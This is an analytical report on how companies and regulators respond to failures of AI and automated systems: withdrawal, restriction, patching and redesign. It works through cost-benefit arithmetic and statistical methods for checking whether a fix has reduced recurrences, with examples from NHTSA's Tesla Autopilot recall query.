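Other owners repaired their systems and kept them. Epic, a medical software company, had sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent researchers found flaws in the model, Epic released a new version that used different inputs and changed the definition of what it was predicting. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data. These changes were more thorough than retraining the old model on extra cases, although a learned component still made the predictions.

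Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems on which other work depended. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided who should receive care, officials had to hurry to create a new process, including training people to make the assessments. Consumer products were also abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them, because customers could see the failures and complain.

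A system that one organisation drops can remain in use elsewhere. Several US cities stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, but its developer still had contracts with dozens of others. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped it, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has kept versions of the software running. Even when a system is removed, *AI Debris* warns that staff may keep using its categories and thresholds as informal rules. An organisation can therefore remove the learned component and still repeat that component's mistakes by hand.

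Governments also cancel systems. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022), produced with the Data Justice Lab, a research group, examines automated systems that public bodies used for tasks such as detecting fraud and deciding when to intervene in families. Carnegie UK counts 61 occasions in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States when a public body "cancelled or paused" a project. The press release, *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), describes all 61 as cancelled. The difference matters because an agency can restart a paused project unchanged.

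Both studies deal mainly with systems that attracted criticism, so they may overstate how often harm is the reason for ending one. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, included projects that organisations dropped before anyone outside had heard of them. They reviewed about 160 sources, then collected cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons into six categories:

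- ethical concerns
- feedback or resistance from the people affected
- technical problems during development
- changes in the organisation's priorities
- lack of money, skills or computing power
- legal concerns

Their cases show that organisations often stop for reasons other than ethics. GM's explanation for closing Cruise's robotaxi business fits the fifth category best, and researchers looking only for safety reasons could miss or misread the case. Johnson and colleagues also suspect that financial pressure contributed to some of the decisions, since few owners publicly explained them.

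### What the withdrawals have in common

The table compares the main cases. The last column lists what the developer or its customers could still use after the withdrawal.

| Case | Who decided | Pressure from outside | What was still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft | Offensive posts in full public view | XiaoIce, in China |
| Cruise's robotaxis | California, then GM | Suspended permits, a fine and strong competitors | GM's driver assistance |
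| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Rite Aid, then the FTC and a court | A lawsuit over its past use, after it had stopped | Ordinary cameras and staff |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Public scrutiny of earlier incidents | Models it had already trained |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Public scrutiny of earlier incidents | GPT-6 Astra |

In every case, the developer or its customers had a fallback, though sometimes a poor one. For example, a GM car with driver assistance doesn't replace a robotaxi for someone who can't drive. None of the withdrawals required the company to close its main business. Cruise came closest, but GM could still sell cars without it.

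Legal compulsion was less common than having a fallback. It clearly restricted Cruise and Rite Aid, which could no longer decide for themselves when their systems could return. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving also took that decision away from the company. OpenAI kept control of the decision and resumed training after each pause when it thought its changes were good enough.

These similarities can't show that a fallback or a legal threat makes withdrawal more likely, because the table includes only withdrawals. Suppose that 1,000 systems failed, companies withdrew 50 of them, and 45 of those 50 had a fallback. If 900 of the 1,000 failed systems had a fallback, companies withdrew 5 per cent of the systems with one (45 of 900) and 5 per cent of those without (5 of 100), so having a fallback made no difference. If only 300 had one, the rates would be 15 per cent (45 of 300) and 0.7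 per cent (5 of 700), so the withdrawal rate would be about 20 times as high for systems with a fallback.

Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems whose owners kept them, so their sample allows some comparison with abandoned systems, but not an estimate of how often withdrawal happens. They chose well-documented cases in which critics had already called for the system's removal, and 60 per cent ended in abandonment, a far higher share than in Xiao and colleagues' broader collection. To measure the effect of a fallback or a lawsuit, researchers would have to select failures without regard to what the developer did next, and record which developers had a fallback, which faced legal action and which withdrew the system.

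## Why are the stronger actions rarely chosen?

Two counts found that withdrawal is rare after AI failures. In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC repository for responses such as suspension, cancellation or removal. They read the 143 matches and discarded 52 in which no AI system was involved, or the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. The remaining 91 cases are 4.3 per cent of the entries, close to the 4.4 per cent that Xiao and colleagues found in the same repository. Neither count covers redesign or narrower use separately, so those actions may be more common.

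The reasons for choosing a fix are harder to study, because companies seldom publish them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found only 48 incidents in the AI Incident Database with an official public response from the organisation allegedly responsible. A response counted even if it acknowledged the incident without explaining its cause or the remedy. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys of general practice or from other industries, as the table shows.

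| Possible explanation | Evidence about AI | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis selects the fix | Repair tools and a small survey | Accident investigators and hospitals |
| Investigators lack a method or authority | Indirect | Hospitals, and some from aviation |
| Software changes are cheap and easy to close | Interviews about cost, but none about closing cases | Completion rates at one hospital |
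| The learned component has no substitute | A survey with mixed results | None |
| A general-purpose model has no clear scope | Interviews and a survey, mostly against | None |
| Competition and revenue penalise withdrawal | Individual cases | Public hospitals, partly against |
| Regulators accept software updates | Individual cases, for and against | None |

### Diagnoses that name their own remedy

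Suppose the online shop's engineers conclude that the chatbot promised refunds because its training data contained too few conversations about them. The obvious remedy is to add more of these conversations. If the engineers had instead blamed the chatbot's authority to write its own refund terms, the obvious remedy would have been to take away that authority. Both explanations can be true of the same failure, but only the second leads to a redesign.

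Some automated repair tools look only for the first kind of cause. *DeepFix* (2026) describes AI agents that debug machine learning projects. They might trace a high error rate to class imbalance, which means that some categories have far fewer training examples than others, and then rank the next steps. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs small language models already in use. It groups a model's failures, labels each group "fixable or external", and searches for a training pipeline π that scores better than the current pipeline π₀:

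f(π) > f(π₀)

This search covers only ways of training the model, so it can't find a rule that limits the chatbot to displaying the official refund page, however well that rule would work.

Debugging a prompt has a similar bias. According to *Promptware Engineering* (2025), developers can't see a language model's internal processes, so they change or remove parts of the prompt to find which part causes the fault. They then adjust that part. This method can find a harmful line, as it did for xAI, but is poorly suited to finding a fault in the model or in what the system allows the model to do.

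There is less evidence about how people choose. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners what to do when conditions change and a deployed model starts to behave abnormally. Retraining was the most common answer, with 21 votes, followed by system alerts (17), more monitoring (16) and replacing the model (10). One practitioner wrote that the best response was to undo the change if possible. None of the reported answers was to narrow the system's use or withdraw it, but the survey apparently didn't offer those options. Retraining is also a natural remedy for changed conditions, the cause given in the question.

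Outside AI, the remedies available sometimes determine which causes investigators identify. *What you find is not always what you fix*, based on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators, reports that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those that already had a practical remedy. An engineer who knows how to retrain a model but has no say over the product may likewise stop after finding a problem in the training data.

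Hospital investigations in Hong Kong provide evidence for and against this explanation. Kwok and colleagues noticed that when investigators named staff behaviour as a root cause, they generally recommended re-educating staff or discussing the incident at a meeting. But in a case involving a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, one of the causes was unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, and the investigators still recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. They seem to have used a standard remedy regardless of the cause.

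Researchers could test the explanation by giving several teams the same failure with different diagnoses, some about the training data and others about the system's authority. If teams recommended retraining whichever diagnosis they received, the diagnosis would not determine the fix.

### Investigators' methods and authority

An investigator may understand that a system needs a redesign but not know how to develop one, or may lack the authority to recommend it. The best evidence for this comes from *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 studies of hospital investigations with 4,579 recommendations. Nine of the studies reported that hospitals used root-cause analysis to find causes, but none reported a specific tool or method for generating recommendations. Hospitals had judged the quality or strength of their own recommendations in only two studies.

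Some of these hospitals may have used a method that the researchers didn't mention, since few of the studies set out to examine how investigators develop recommendations. But *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* also cites earlier research showing that investigators spend little time on recommendations compared with the rest of the process.

The Action Hierarchy, a ranking of corrective actions by strength, has existed since 2001, but strong actions were still rare in the recent Australian reports. A team can use the hierarchy to grade a proposed redesign, but it still has to think of the redesign and get it approved.

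Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, asked 110 health workers and safety experts, 99 of them in Australia, about both problems. Only about half of those who completed the survey agreed that investigators had the right tools, guidance and support. In interviews and focus groups, participants described a "learned powerlessness", in which they left solutions out of their reports because they expected executives to reject them as too expensive. Executives also weakened recommendations before signing them off, especially if the changes needed money or might seem to criticise the health service. A participant from New South Wales said the 60-day deadline made recommendations rushed and wanted another month.

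Most participants worked in safety and quality roles, and only five of the 79 who gave their position were executives. Executives might describe some of the rejected ideas as impractical. Participants also said executive review could improve recommendations, for instance by alerting a team to similar work elsewhere.

The same reluctance exists in aviation. Vector (2020), a magazine from New Zealand's aviation regulator, quotes an expert who finds it understandable that internal investigators hesitate to ask their chief executive hard questions. It suggests that some organisations hire an outside investigator.

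The evidence about AI developers is indirect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists playbooks for responding to AI security incidents as something organisations could still develop. Its suggestions for AI providers include retraining, returning to a known-safe version of a model and restricting what an agent can do. These options are well known, but many organisations may lack a procedure for choosing between them.

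Fear of legal liability could also discourage investigators from recommending stronger actions. A written recommendation to withdraw a product could be used against the organisation in court if managers rejected it and someone was later hurt. *AI Debris* proposes a formal procedure for withdrawing failed systems, which includes preserving records, reviewing the incident and assigning responsibility. It warns that without some legal protection for honest disclosure, only the organisations with the least to hide may adopt the procedure.

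If authority matters, companies whose investigators can stop a release should choose stronger actions than companies whose investigators report to the product's manager. No study described here makes that comparison.

### Cost and ease of completion

The shop can add a line to the chatbot's prompt in minutes, and the engineer can mark the problem as fixed the same day. A redesign might need work from several teams and a manager's approval, and could delay other features.

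*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much work the stronger actions take. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that build AI agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in full or pilot use. Fourteen of the interviewed teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. Teams reported that fine-tuning took substantial work and was fragile, since they had to retrain whenever the underlying model changed. They preferred prompts because they could control and revise them quickly.

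These answers concern how teams build agents, not how they respond to failures. They suggest that cost affects the choice between a prompt patch and retraining, both of which rank low, but they don't show that cost is why teams rarely choose redesign. Cost could also help explain why one US hospital completed a smaller share of its strong actions than of its weaker ones, but that hospital was not repairing software.

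An easy fix is more attractive when nobody will know for a long time whether it worked. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. Pan and colleagues report that agents handling insurance work got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses. An engineer could close such a case months before learning whether the fix worked. Small experiments can also make a fix look better than it is. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (2026) found that some fixes that worked in small experiments made predictions worse on larger datasets.

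Some strong actions are technically easy, so engineering effort can't fully explain why they are rarely chosen. Switching off a feature usually takes less work than retraining the model behind it, but losing the feature is a bigger drawback than the work involved.

### Systems without a substitute

Google could remove the label "gorilla" from its photo app, but it couldn't replace the image classifier with hand-written rules. The learned component provides most of what customers want from the product. In such cases, the only way to remove it is to stop offering the service.

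In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 26 per cent of respondents with deployed agents said they had no meaningful baseline, such as existing software or human work, to compare their agent with. Another 39 per cent had compared their agent with an alternative, and 83 per cent of those respondents preferred the agent.

But many of these agents had a substitute, because people used to do the work. Eighty per cent of respondents said they built agents to increase productivity, and 72 per cent wanted to reduce the hours people spent on a task. Going back to human staff would be possible, though slower and more expensive.

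The explanation therefore fits image recognition and open-ended conversation better than refund questions or insurance forms. It would be less convincing if developers patched systems that have a ready substitute as often as systems that don't.

### The scope of a general-purpose model

Waymo can exclude a road or an hour of the day from its service. A company that sells a general-purpose language model can't easily list every situation in which customers will use it, let alone exclude the dangerous ones. This might explain why such companies patch the model instead of narrowing its use.

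But the organisations that build products from these models do restrict them. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used predefined workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. In the survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Some teams gave agents read-only access, so they could write fault reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Others made agents work through an interface that hid most of the system.

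The lack of a clear scope therefore explains the choices of companies that supply general-purpose models better than those of their business customers. But even the suppliers can restrict a model's tools or internet access, as OpenAI did during training.

These findings also give some reason to doubt that developers avoid strong actions. Giving an agent read-only access from the start is a strong precaution, but a count of corrective actions leaves it out because it came before any failure. When the agent later makes a mistake, the team may reasonably patch the prompt, since the agent can do little damage. Such restrictions are probably more common in the sample than among teams in general, because the sample consists of deployed systems and draws heavily on the researchers' professional networks. Teams that failed after giving their agents more freedom are less likely to be in it.

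### Revenue, rivals and regulators

Withdrawing a service costs a company revenue and may send its customers to a rival, whereas a patch lets the service continue. Waymo's refusal to suspend service during school travel times fits this explanation, but outsiders can't tell how much the loss of revenue influenced the decision.

Companies can also have financial reasons to withdraw a system, as General Motors did when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. If revenue influences the decision, companies would withdraw loss-making systems more readily than profitable ones after equally serious failures. Nobody appears to have tested this.

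Strong actions can be rare even without competition. Public hospitals in Hong Kong and Australia don't compete for customers as AI companies do, yet only 2 to 8 per cent of their recommendations were strong. Because these hospitals have tight budgets, the figures are better evidence against competition as a general explanation than against cost.

Regulators may also influence the choice. Waymo's school bus recall offered only a software update, and NHTSA opened its query into that remedy almost 11 months later. A manufacturer that expects an update to satisfy a regulator has little reason to offer a costlier restriction. European law could discourage redesign, since a significant design change can bring an older system under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

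Other regulators have demanded more. California banned Waymo from freeways, and the FTC banned Rite Aid's facial recognition. If companies choose weak actions largely because regulators accept updates, stronger actions should be more common where companies must prove that a fix works before resuming service. This explanation matters less for chatbots, whose developers can change a prompt without filing a recall.

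### When the weaker action does less harm

The best defence of weak actions is that a flawed system may still be better than whatever would replace it. In an invented example, robotaxis in a city have two serious crashes a year, while human drivers would have 20 over the same distance. One of the two robotaxi crashes comes from a known software fault, and the other could happen anywhere. The table compares the expected number of crashes if human drivers take over some or all of the miles.

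| Response to the fault | Robotaxi crashes | Human drivers' crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Withdraw every robotaxi | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Exclude the 10% of miles where the fault can occur | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Exclude only 1% of miles, if the fault can occur only there | 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.19 |

Withdrawal would cause 18 extra crashes. Excluding a tenth of the miles would also do more harm than good, but excluding 1 per cent would prevent 0.81 crashes a year. A software patch would prevent more crashes than the 1 per cent exclusion if it removed more than 81 per cent of the crashes caused by the fault.

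A good overall safety record is therefore a strong reason not to withdraw a system, but a weak reason not to restrict it narrowly. To decide on a narrow restriction, the developer needs to compare the system with its alternative in the situations where the fault occurs. Pan and colleagues found that only 39 per cent of respondents compared their agents with an alternative, which suggests that many developers couldn't make this comparison from their own data.

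Lost service matters too, even when it doesn't cause physical harm. In the earlier example of the online shop, a patch left 20 false refund promises a year, and adding a restriction reduced the number to 1. The restriction therefore prevented 19 more failures, but it also kept 95,000 conversations away from the chatbot. Suppose each of those conversations represents $20 in lost service, for a total of $1.9 million:

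break-even harm = cost of the restriction / extra failures prevented = $1,900,000 / 19 = $100,000

The restriction is worth its cost only if the expected harm of a failure is more than $100,000. Expected harm is an average that includes failures with no consequences. If one failure in 50 causes $5 million of harm and the others cause none, the expected harm is $100,000. A false promise of a $20 refund causes far less harm than that, so the shop should rely on the patch. The expected harm from a chatbot giving a wrong drug dose might well be more than $100,000.

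### When the patch may not work

The break-even figure depends on how well the patch works, because a better patch leaves fewer failures for the restriction to prevent.

| Failures the patch removes | Extra failures the restriction prevents | Break-even harm per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | $20,000 |
| 25% | 71.25 | About $26,700 |
| 50% | 47.5 | $40,000 |
| 80% | 19 | $100,000 |
| 95% | 4.75 | $400,000 |

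Suppose the developer thinks the patch is equally likely to remove 80 per cent of failures or none. The restriction would then prevent an average of 57 more failures than the patch, halfway between 19 and 95, and the break-even harm would fall to about $33,300 per failure. If each failure causes $60,000 of expected harm, the restriction is worthwhile, although it wouldn't be if the patch were certain to remove 80 per cent.

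Uncertainty about the patch's effect lowers the break-even figure only if it lowers the average effect. An even chance of 65 or 95 per cent still averages 80, so the figure stays at $100,000. But a patch that seems to remove 80 per cent of failures can be at most 20 percentage points better than expected, while it can be 80 points worse even if it does no harm. Developers who rely on their most optimistic test result will therefore tend to reject restrictions that are worth having.

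A temporary restriction can be a sensible compromise. With expected harm of $60,000 per failure, restricting the chatbot for a month would lose about $63,000 net if the patch worked, while leaving it unrestricted for a month would lose about $317,000 net if the patch did nothing. The developer could restrict the chatbot while testing the patch, then lift the restriction if the results were good. The tests would need simulated conversations, because the restricted chatbot would have only about 417 real ones a month.

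### Who pays and who benefits

The calculation so far counts all costs and harms equally, whoever bears them, but a company may consider only its own. If it pays for a tenth of the harm, because most victims never claim compensation, the restriction saves it money only when a failure causes more than $1 million of harm.

The company may also count costs that aren't losses to society. Suppose four-fifths of the $1.9 million is business that moves to a rival, which serves the customers equally well. Society then loses only $380,000, and its break-even figure is $20,000 of harm per failure. If the harm per failure is between $20,000 and $1 million, the restriction would benefit society but cost the company money, so a regulator would have good reason to require the stronger action even though the company has sound commercial reasons to choose the weaker one.

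Even if the total benefit is large, the people at risk may not share it. Robotaxi passengers get a convenient ride, while children getting off a school bus bear some of the risk without choosing to. Rite Aid hoped to reduce shoplifting, but the shoppers its system wrongly identified bore much of the harm.

If harm to people who neither chose the system nor benefit from it counts twice as much, the original break-even figure is halved to $50,000. A stricter view is that convenience for users never justifies putting other people at risk, but that principle would also rule out ordinary driving.

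## How can anyone tell whether a failure has recurred?

The choice between a patch and a restriction depends on how well the patch works, which developers can learn only by measuring how often the failure comes back. A recurrence is a new failure of the same kind, by a stated definition, after a corrective action has taken effect. The rate is a simple fraction:

recurrence rate = failures of the same kind after the fix / occasions on which that failure could have occurred

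The second number is the exposure, which is the number of refund conversations for the online shop's chatbot, or the number of stopped school buses the car meets for a robotaxi near a school. Calculating the rate therefore requires a definition of the failure, a count of exposures, and a record of which version was running each time. The version matters because a failure in a car that hasn't yet received the fix isn't evidence that the fix doesn't work.

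### What counts as the same failure?

Suppose the shop's chatbot made false promises to customers who mentioned a rival's refund policy, and the shop patched the prompt. Engineers then read 50,000 conversations from before the patch and 50,000 from after. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Definition of the failure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false refund promise after the customer mentions a rival's policy | 10 | 0 | 100% |
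| Any false refund promise | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| Any false statement about the shop's terms | 400 | 380 | 5% |

The patch was a complete success by the narrowest definition, but it looks useless by the broadest, where a fall from 400 failures to 380 could easily be chance. The last two rows count the same 20 prevented failures, which are 40% of 50 but only 5% of 400.

A team should write down what counts as a recurrence before it sees the results, preferably with two definitions. A narrow definition based on the cause tests whether the fix did what the engineers intended, while a broad one based on the harm tests whether they found the causes that mattered. Waymo's school bus fix may have succeeded by a narrow definition and failed by a broad one.

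### How many failure-free cases are enough?

If the chatbot makes a false promise with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each exposure has probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* exposures is 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* exposures without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

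The shop's original failure rate was 1 in 1,000. After 500 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the new rate is 6 in 1,000, six times the old rate. At 100,000 refund conversations a year, the shop needs 3,000 clean conversations (11 days) to show any fall and 30,000 (nearly four months) to show a tenfold fall. If metal used to get into the hospital's MRI room once every two to five years, the hospital needs 6 to 15 years without an incident to show that its new door has helped.

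A single failure doesn't ruin the test, but it makes the test longer.

| Failures seen after the fix | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | About 63,000 |
| 5 | About 10,500 | About 105,000 |

The shop has to choose the length of the test in advance, because an engineer who keeps extending it until the result looks good is more likely to get a good result by chance.

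These tests are also hard to pass. If a patch cuts the failure rate exactly tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 conversations will still find three failures on average, and has only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The true rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for the test to have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. A failure during the test therefore doesn't prove that the patch reduced the rate less than tenfold.

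The calculation treats the old rate as known, though it is usually an estimate too. Suppose the shop found 10 false promises in 10,000 conversations before the patch and 3 in 10,000 after it. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 13 failures would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of 3 or fewer in the later one would be 4.6 per cent. With 4 failures after the patch, the chance of 4 or fewer would be 9 per cent, so even a fall from 10 to 4 is fairly weak evidence that the rate dropped.

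The independence of test cases matters as much as their number. If engineers produce 3,000 test conversations by rewording 30 scenarios, a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the other 99. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent exposures, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### Changes in use and in reporting

Failures can become rarer even when the model stays the same. If a shop loses half its customers, its chatbot will probably make half as many false promises. Dividing the number of false promises by the number of conversations corrects for this, but not for a change in what customers ask about.

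Suppose the chatbot makes a false promise in 1 of every 2,000 ordinary refund conversations and in 1 of every 100 conversations about unwanted gifts. In January it has 6,000 ordinary conversations and 2,000 about gifts, so the shop should expect 23 false promises. In March it has 8,000 ordinary conversations and none about gifts, so the shop should expect 4. A patch installed in February that did nothing would appear to have removed 83 per cent of the failures.

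The shop could avoid this by comparing gift conversations only with other gift conversations. It could also randomly assign customers to the old or new version during the same weeks, although some would then encounter the known fault.

Under-reporting makes the test longer still:

reported failures = exposures × failure rate × share of failures reported

If customers report only one false promise in ten, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations produces one report per 10,000 conversations. The shop then needs 30,000 conversations without a report to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 300,000, or three years' worth, to show that it has fallen tenfold.

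The shop can estimate the relative change in false promises by comparing reports from before and after the fix, but only if customers report the same share of them in both periods. If they used to report half of the false promises and now report a fifth, reports fall by 60 per cent even if there are just as many false promises. Publicity can increase the share reported, because people who have read about a failure are more likely to notice and report it.

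### Regression tests and medical device checks

A regression test set is a stored collection of cases that every new version must handle correctly. Developers who run one define the failure, know the number of cases and choose the version. These tests are quick and can catch both the old failure and regressions caused by retraining. But the pass rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in use, because customers bring cases that nobody stored. Outsiders can repeat the test only if the developer publishes the cases and gives them access to the model, but published cases may end up in training data.

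An effectiveness check is a planned measurement of whether a corrective action worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 into its quality rules for medical devices since February 2026. The standard requires manufacturers to review the effectiveness of each corrective action and verify that it doesn't harm the device's safety or performance. The FDA's earlier rules had a similar requirement.

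Neither version fixes a sample size or an observation period, so the quality of the check depends on the manufacturer's plan. A company that waits three months, sees no complaints and closes the case has formally complied, but it may have learned very little. The medical laboratory that counted an action as effective if the problem did not recur had the same difficulty. FDA inspectors can read the records of these checks, but the public usually can't.

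The term "effectiveness check" has a second meaning in FDA recalls, where it confirms that customers received the recall notice and acted on it. A recall can pass that check even if the repair does nothing.

### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. It covers driverless cars and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must stay fully engaged. Companies must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and at least one of these things happened: someone died, someone went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, or an airbag deployed.

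According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the published crash counts are not adjusted for mileage. The agency also warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report, so a fall in reports after that date could come partly from the new rules.

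Reporting also depends on how much data a car sends to its maker. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 submission by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the other a month after it happened, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the collection to detect reportable crashes.

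Tesla receives much more data from its cars and files about 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 in total, according to ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*. That share isn't enough to conclude that Tesla's system is more dangerous than Ford's, because a company that detects more of its crashes will report more.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was within its deployment scope. ClubAlfa, citing an investigation by the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla has these fields blacked out in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost nothing. NHTSA still sees the originals, but without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after the car received a fix.

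A Tesla Model Y left an interstate in Missouri in April 2025 and hit a guardrail, killing the driver. Local coverage didn't mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that the system was engaged and the car was travelling at 73 mph. Readers still can't tell from this whether the crash repeated a failure that Tesla had already tried to correct.

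NHTSA uses a "Same Incident ID" to link reports about the same crash and a "Same Vehicle ID" to link crashes involving the same car. Neither field groups crashes that happened in the same way, which would be necessary to count recurrences.

### The query into Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to check the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall two and a half years before it opened one into Waymo's school bus fix. In the Tesla query, the agency asked for nearly everything needed to measure recurrence.

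Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with the system, about two million vehicles, because its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By then, NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

The remedy was a software update with five parts:

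- larger and more prominent warnings on some models
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the lever

The last part addressed the risk that a driver who nudged the wheel could switch off the automatic steering without noticing, while the cruise control stayed on. With the new setting, the nudge switches off both, and the car slows down enough to alert the driver.

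On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened the query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites concern about 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla on 6 May, divides the crashes into three types. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and five followed an accidental steering override that left the cruise control on.

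Twenty crashes are enough to show that the update didn't eliminate these types of crash, but not whether it made them rarer. Suppose the old rate was 40 crashes per billion miles on Autopilot. If the updated cars had driven a billion such miles by April, 20 crashes would mean the rate had halved. If they had driven 500 million, the rate would not have changed.

The 20 crashes also aren't comparable to the 956 that NHTSA reviewed in the original investigation. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in more than half of the 956, there was too little data, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant. NHTSA had already filtered the 20 in a similar way by counting only crashes of the three types.

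NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without Autopilot from January 2021 until the recall. For the period after that, it asked for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update. The weekly totals would let it compare cars with and without the update in the same week, when weather and traffic were much the same. At the end of March 2024, about 209,000 recalled cars still lacked the update. Owners who are slow to install software may drive differently, but this comparison would still be better than comparing winter driving with summer driving.

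The agency also asked for each car's software version and the date the car received the fix, because Tesla had already changed the fix by adjusting the sensitivity of the checks that follow Autopilot's activation. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, so a drop in skidding crashes might have nothing to do with the recall.

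NHTSA asked Tesla, for at least some parts of the remedy, whether it had predicted the percentage of crashes the change would prevent and how it had calculated the figure. A prediction made before the results are known is much harder to reinterpret afterwards. Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's fix, told Fortune (2024) he found it hard to believe that Tesla had much analysis showing the changes would improve safety.

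Some checks can be done without waiting for crashes. At its research centre, NHTSA compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and could not find a difference in when the warnings began. The update may still have made a difference with the camera uncovered. But the test directly checked one part of the system in a small number of drives, whereas getting the same result from crash data might have taken months.

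The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Five of the 20 crashes were the type this setting addresses, so the agency asked how many cars had it switched on each week.

The official record of the recall's progress doesn't include that number. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, as remedied by the end of 2025. A car counts as remedied once it has the update, even if its owner never turns on the optional setting. Like the FDA's recall checks, the figure measures how far the fix has spread, so it can't be used to tell whether the fix has prevented any crashes.

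NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after it opened its query into Tesla's Autopilot fix. It could seek further remedies or make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November 2026, describes three crashes in which Tesla's records showed that one of its two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), was engaged. FSD is the more advanced system, and NHTSA's letter excludes it from the query. Because the version is blacked out, outsiders can't tell which system was on, so they can't tell whether such a crash belongs in the count.

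### Investigations that closed after software updates

NHTSA has closed other Tesla investigations after software updates. One covered nearly 695,000 vehicles and concerned "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no visible reason. According to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA closed it because reports fell sharply after the updates, no crashes or injuries were reported, and the safety risk was low.

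A sharp fall in complaints is reasonable evidence that the software updates helped, especially if the number of cars stayed about the same. Some drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped complaining about it. Monthly complaint counts for each software version would help to separate these explanations.

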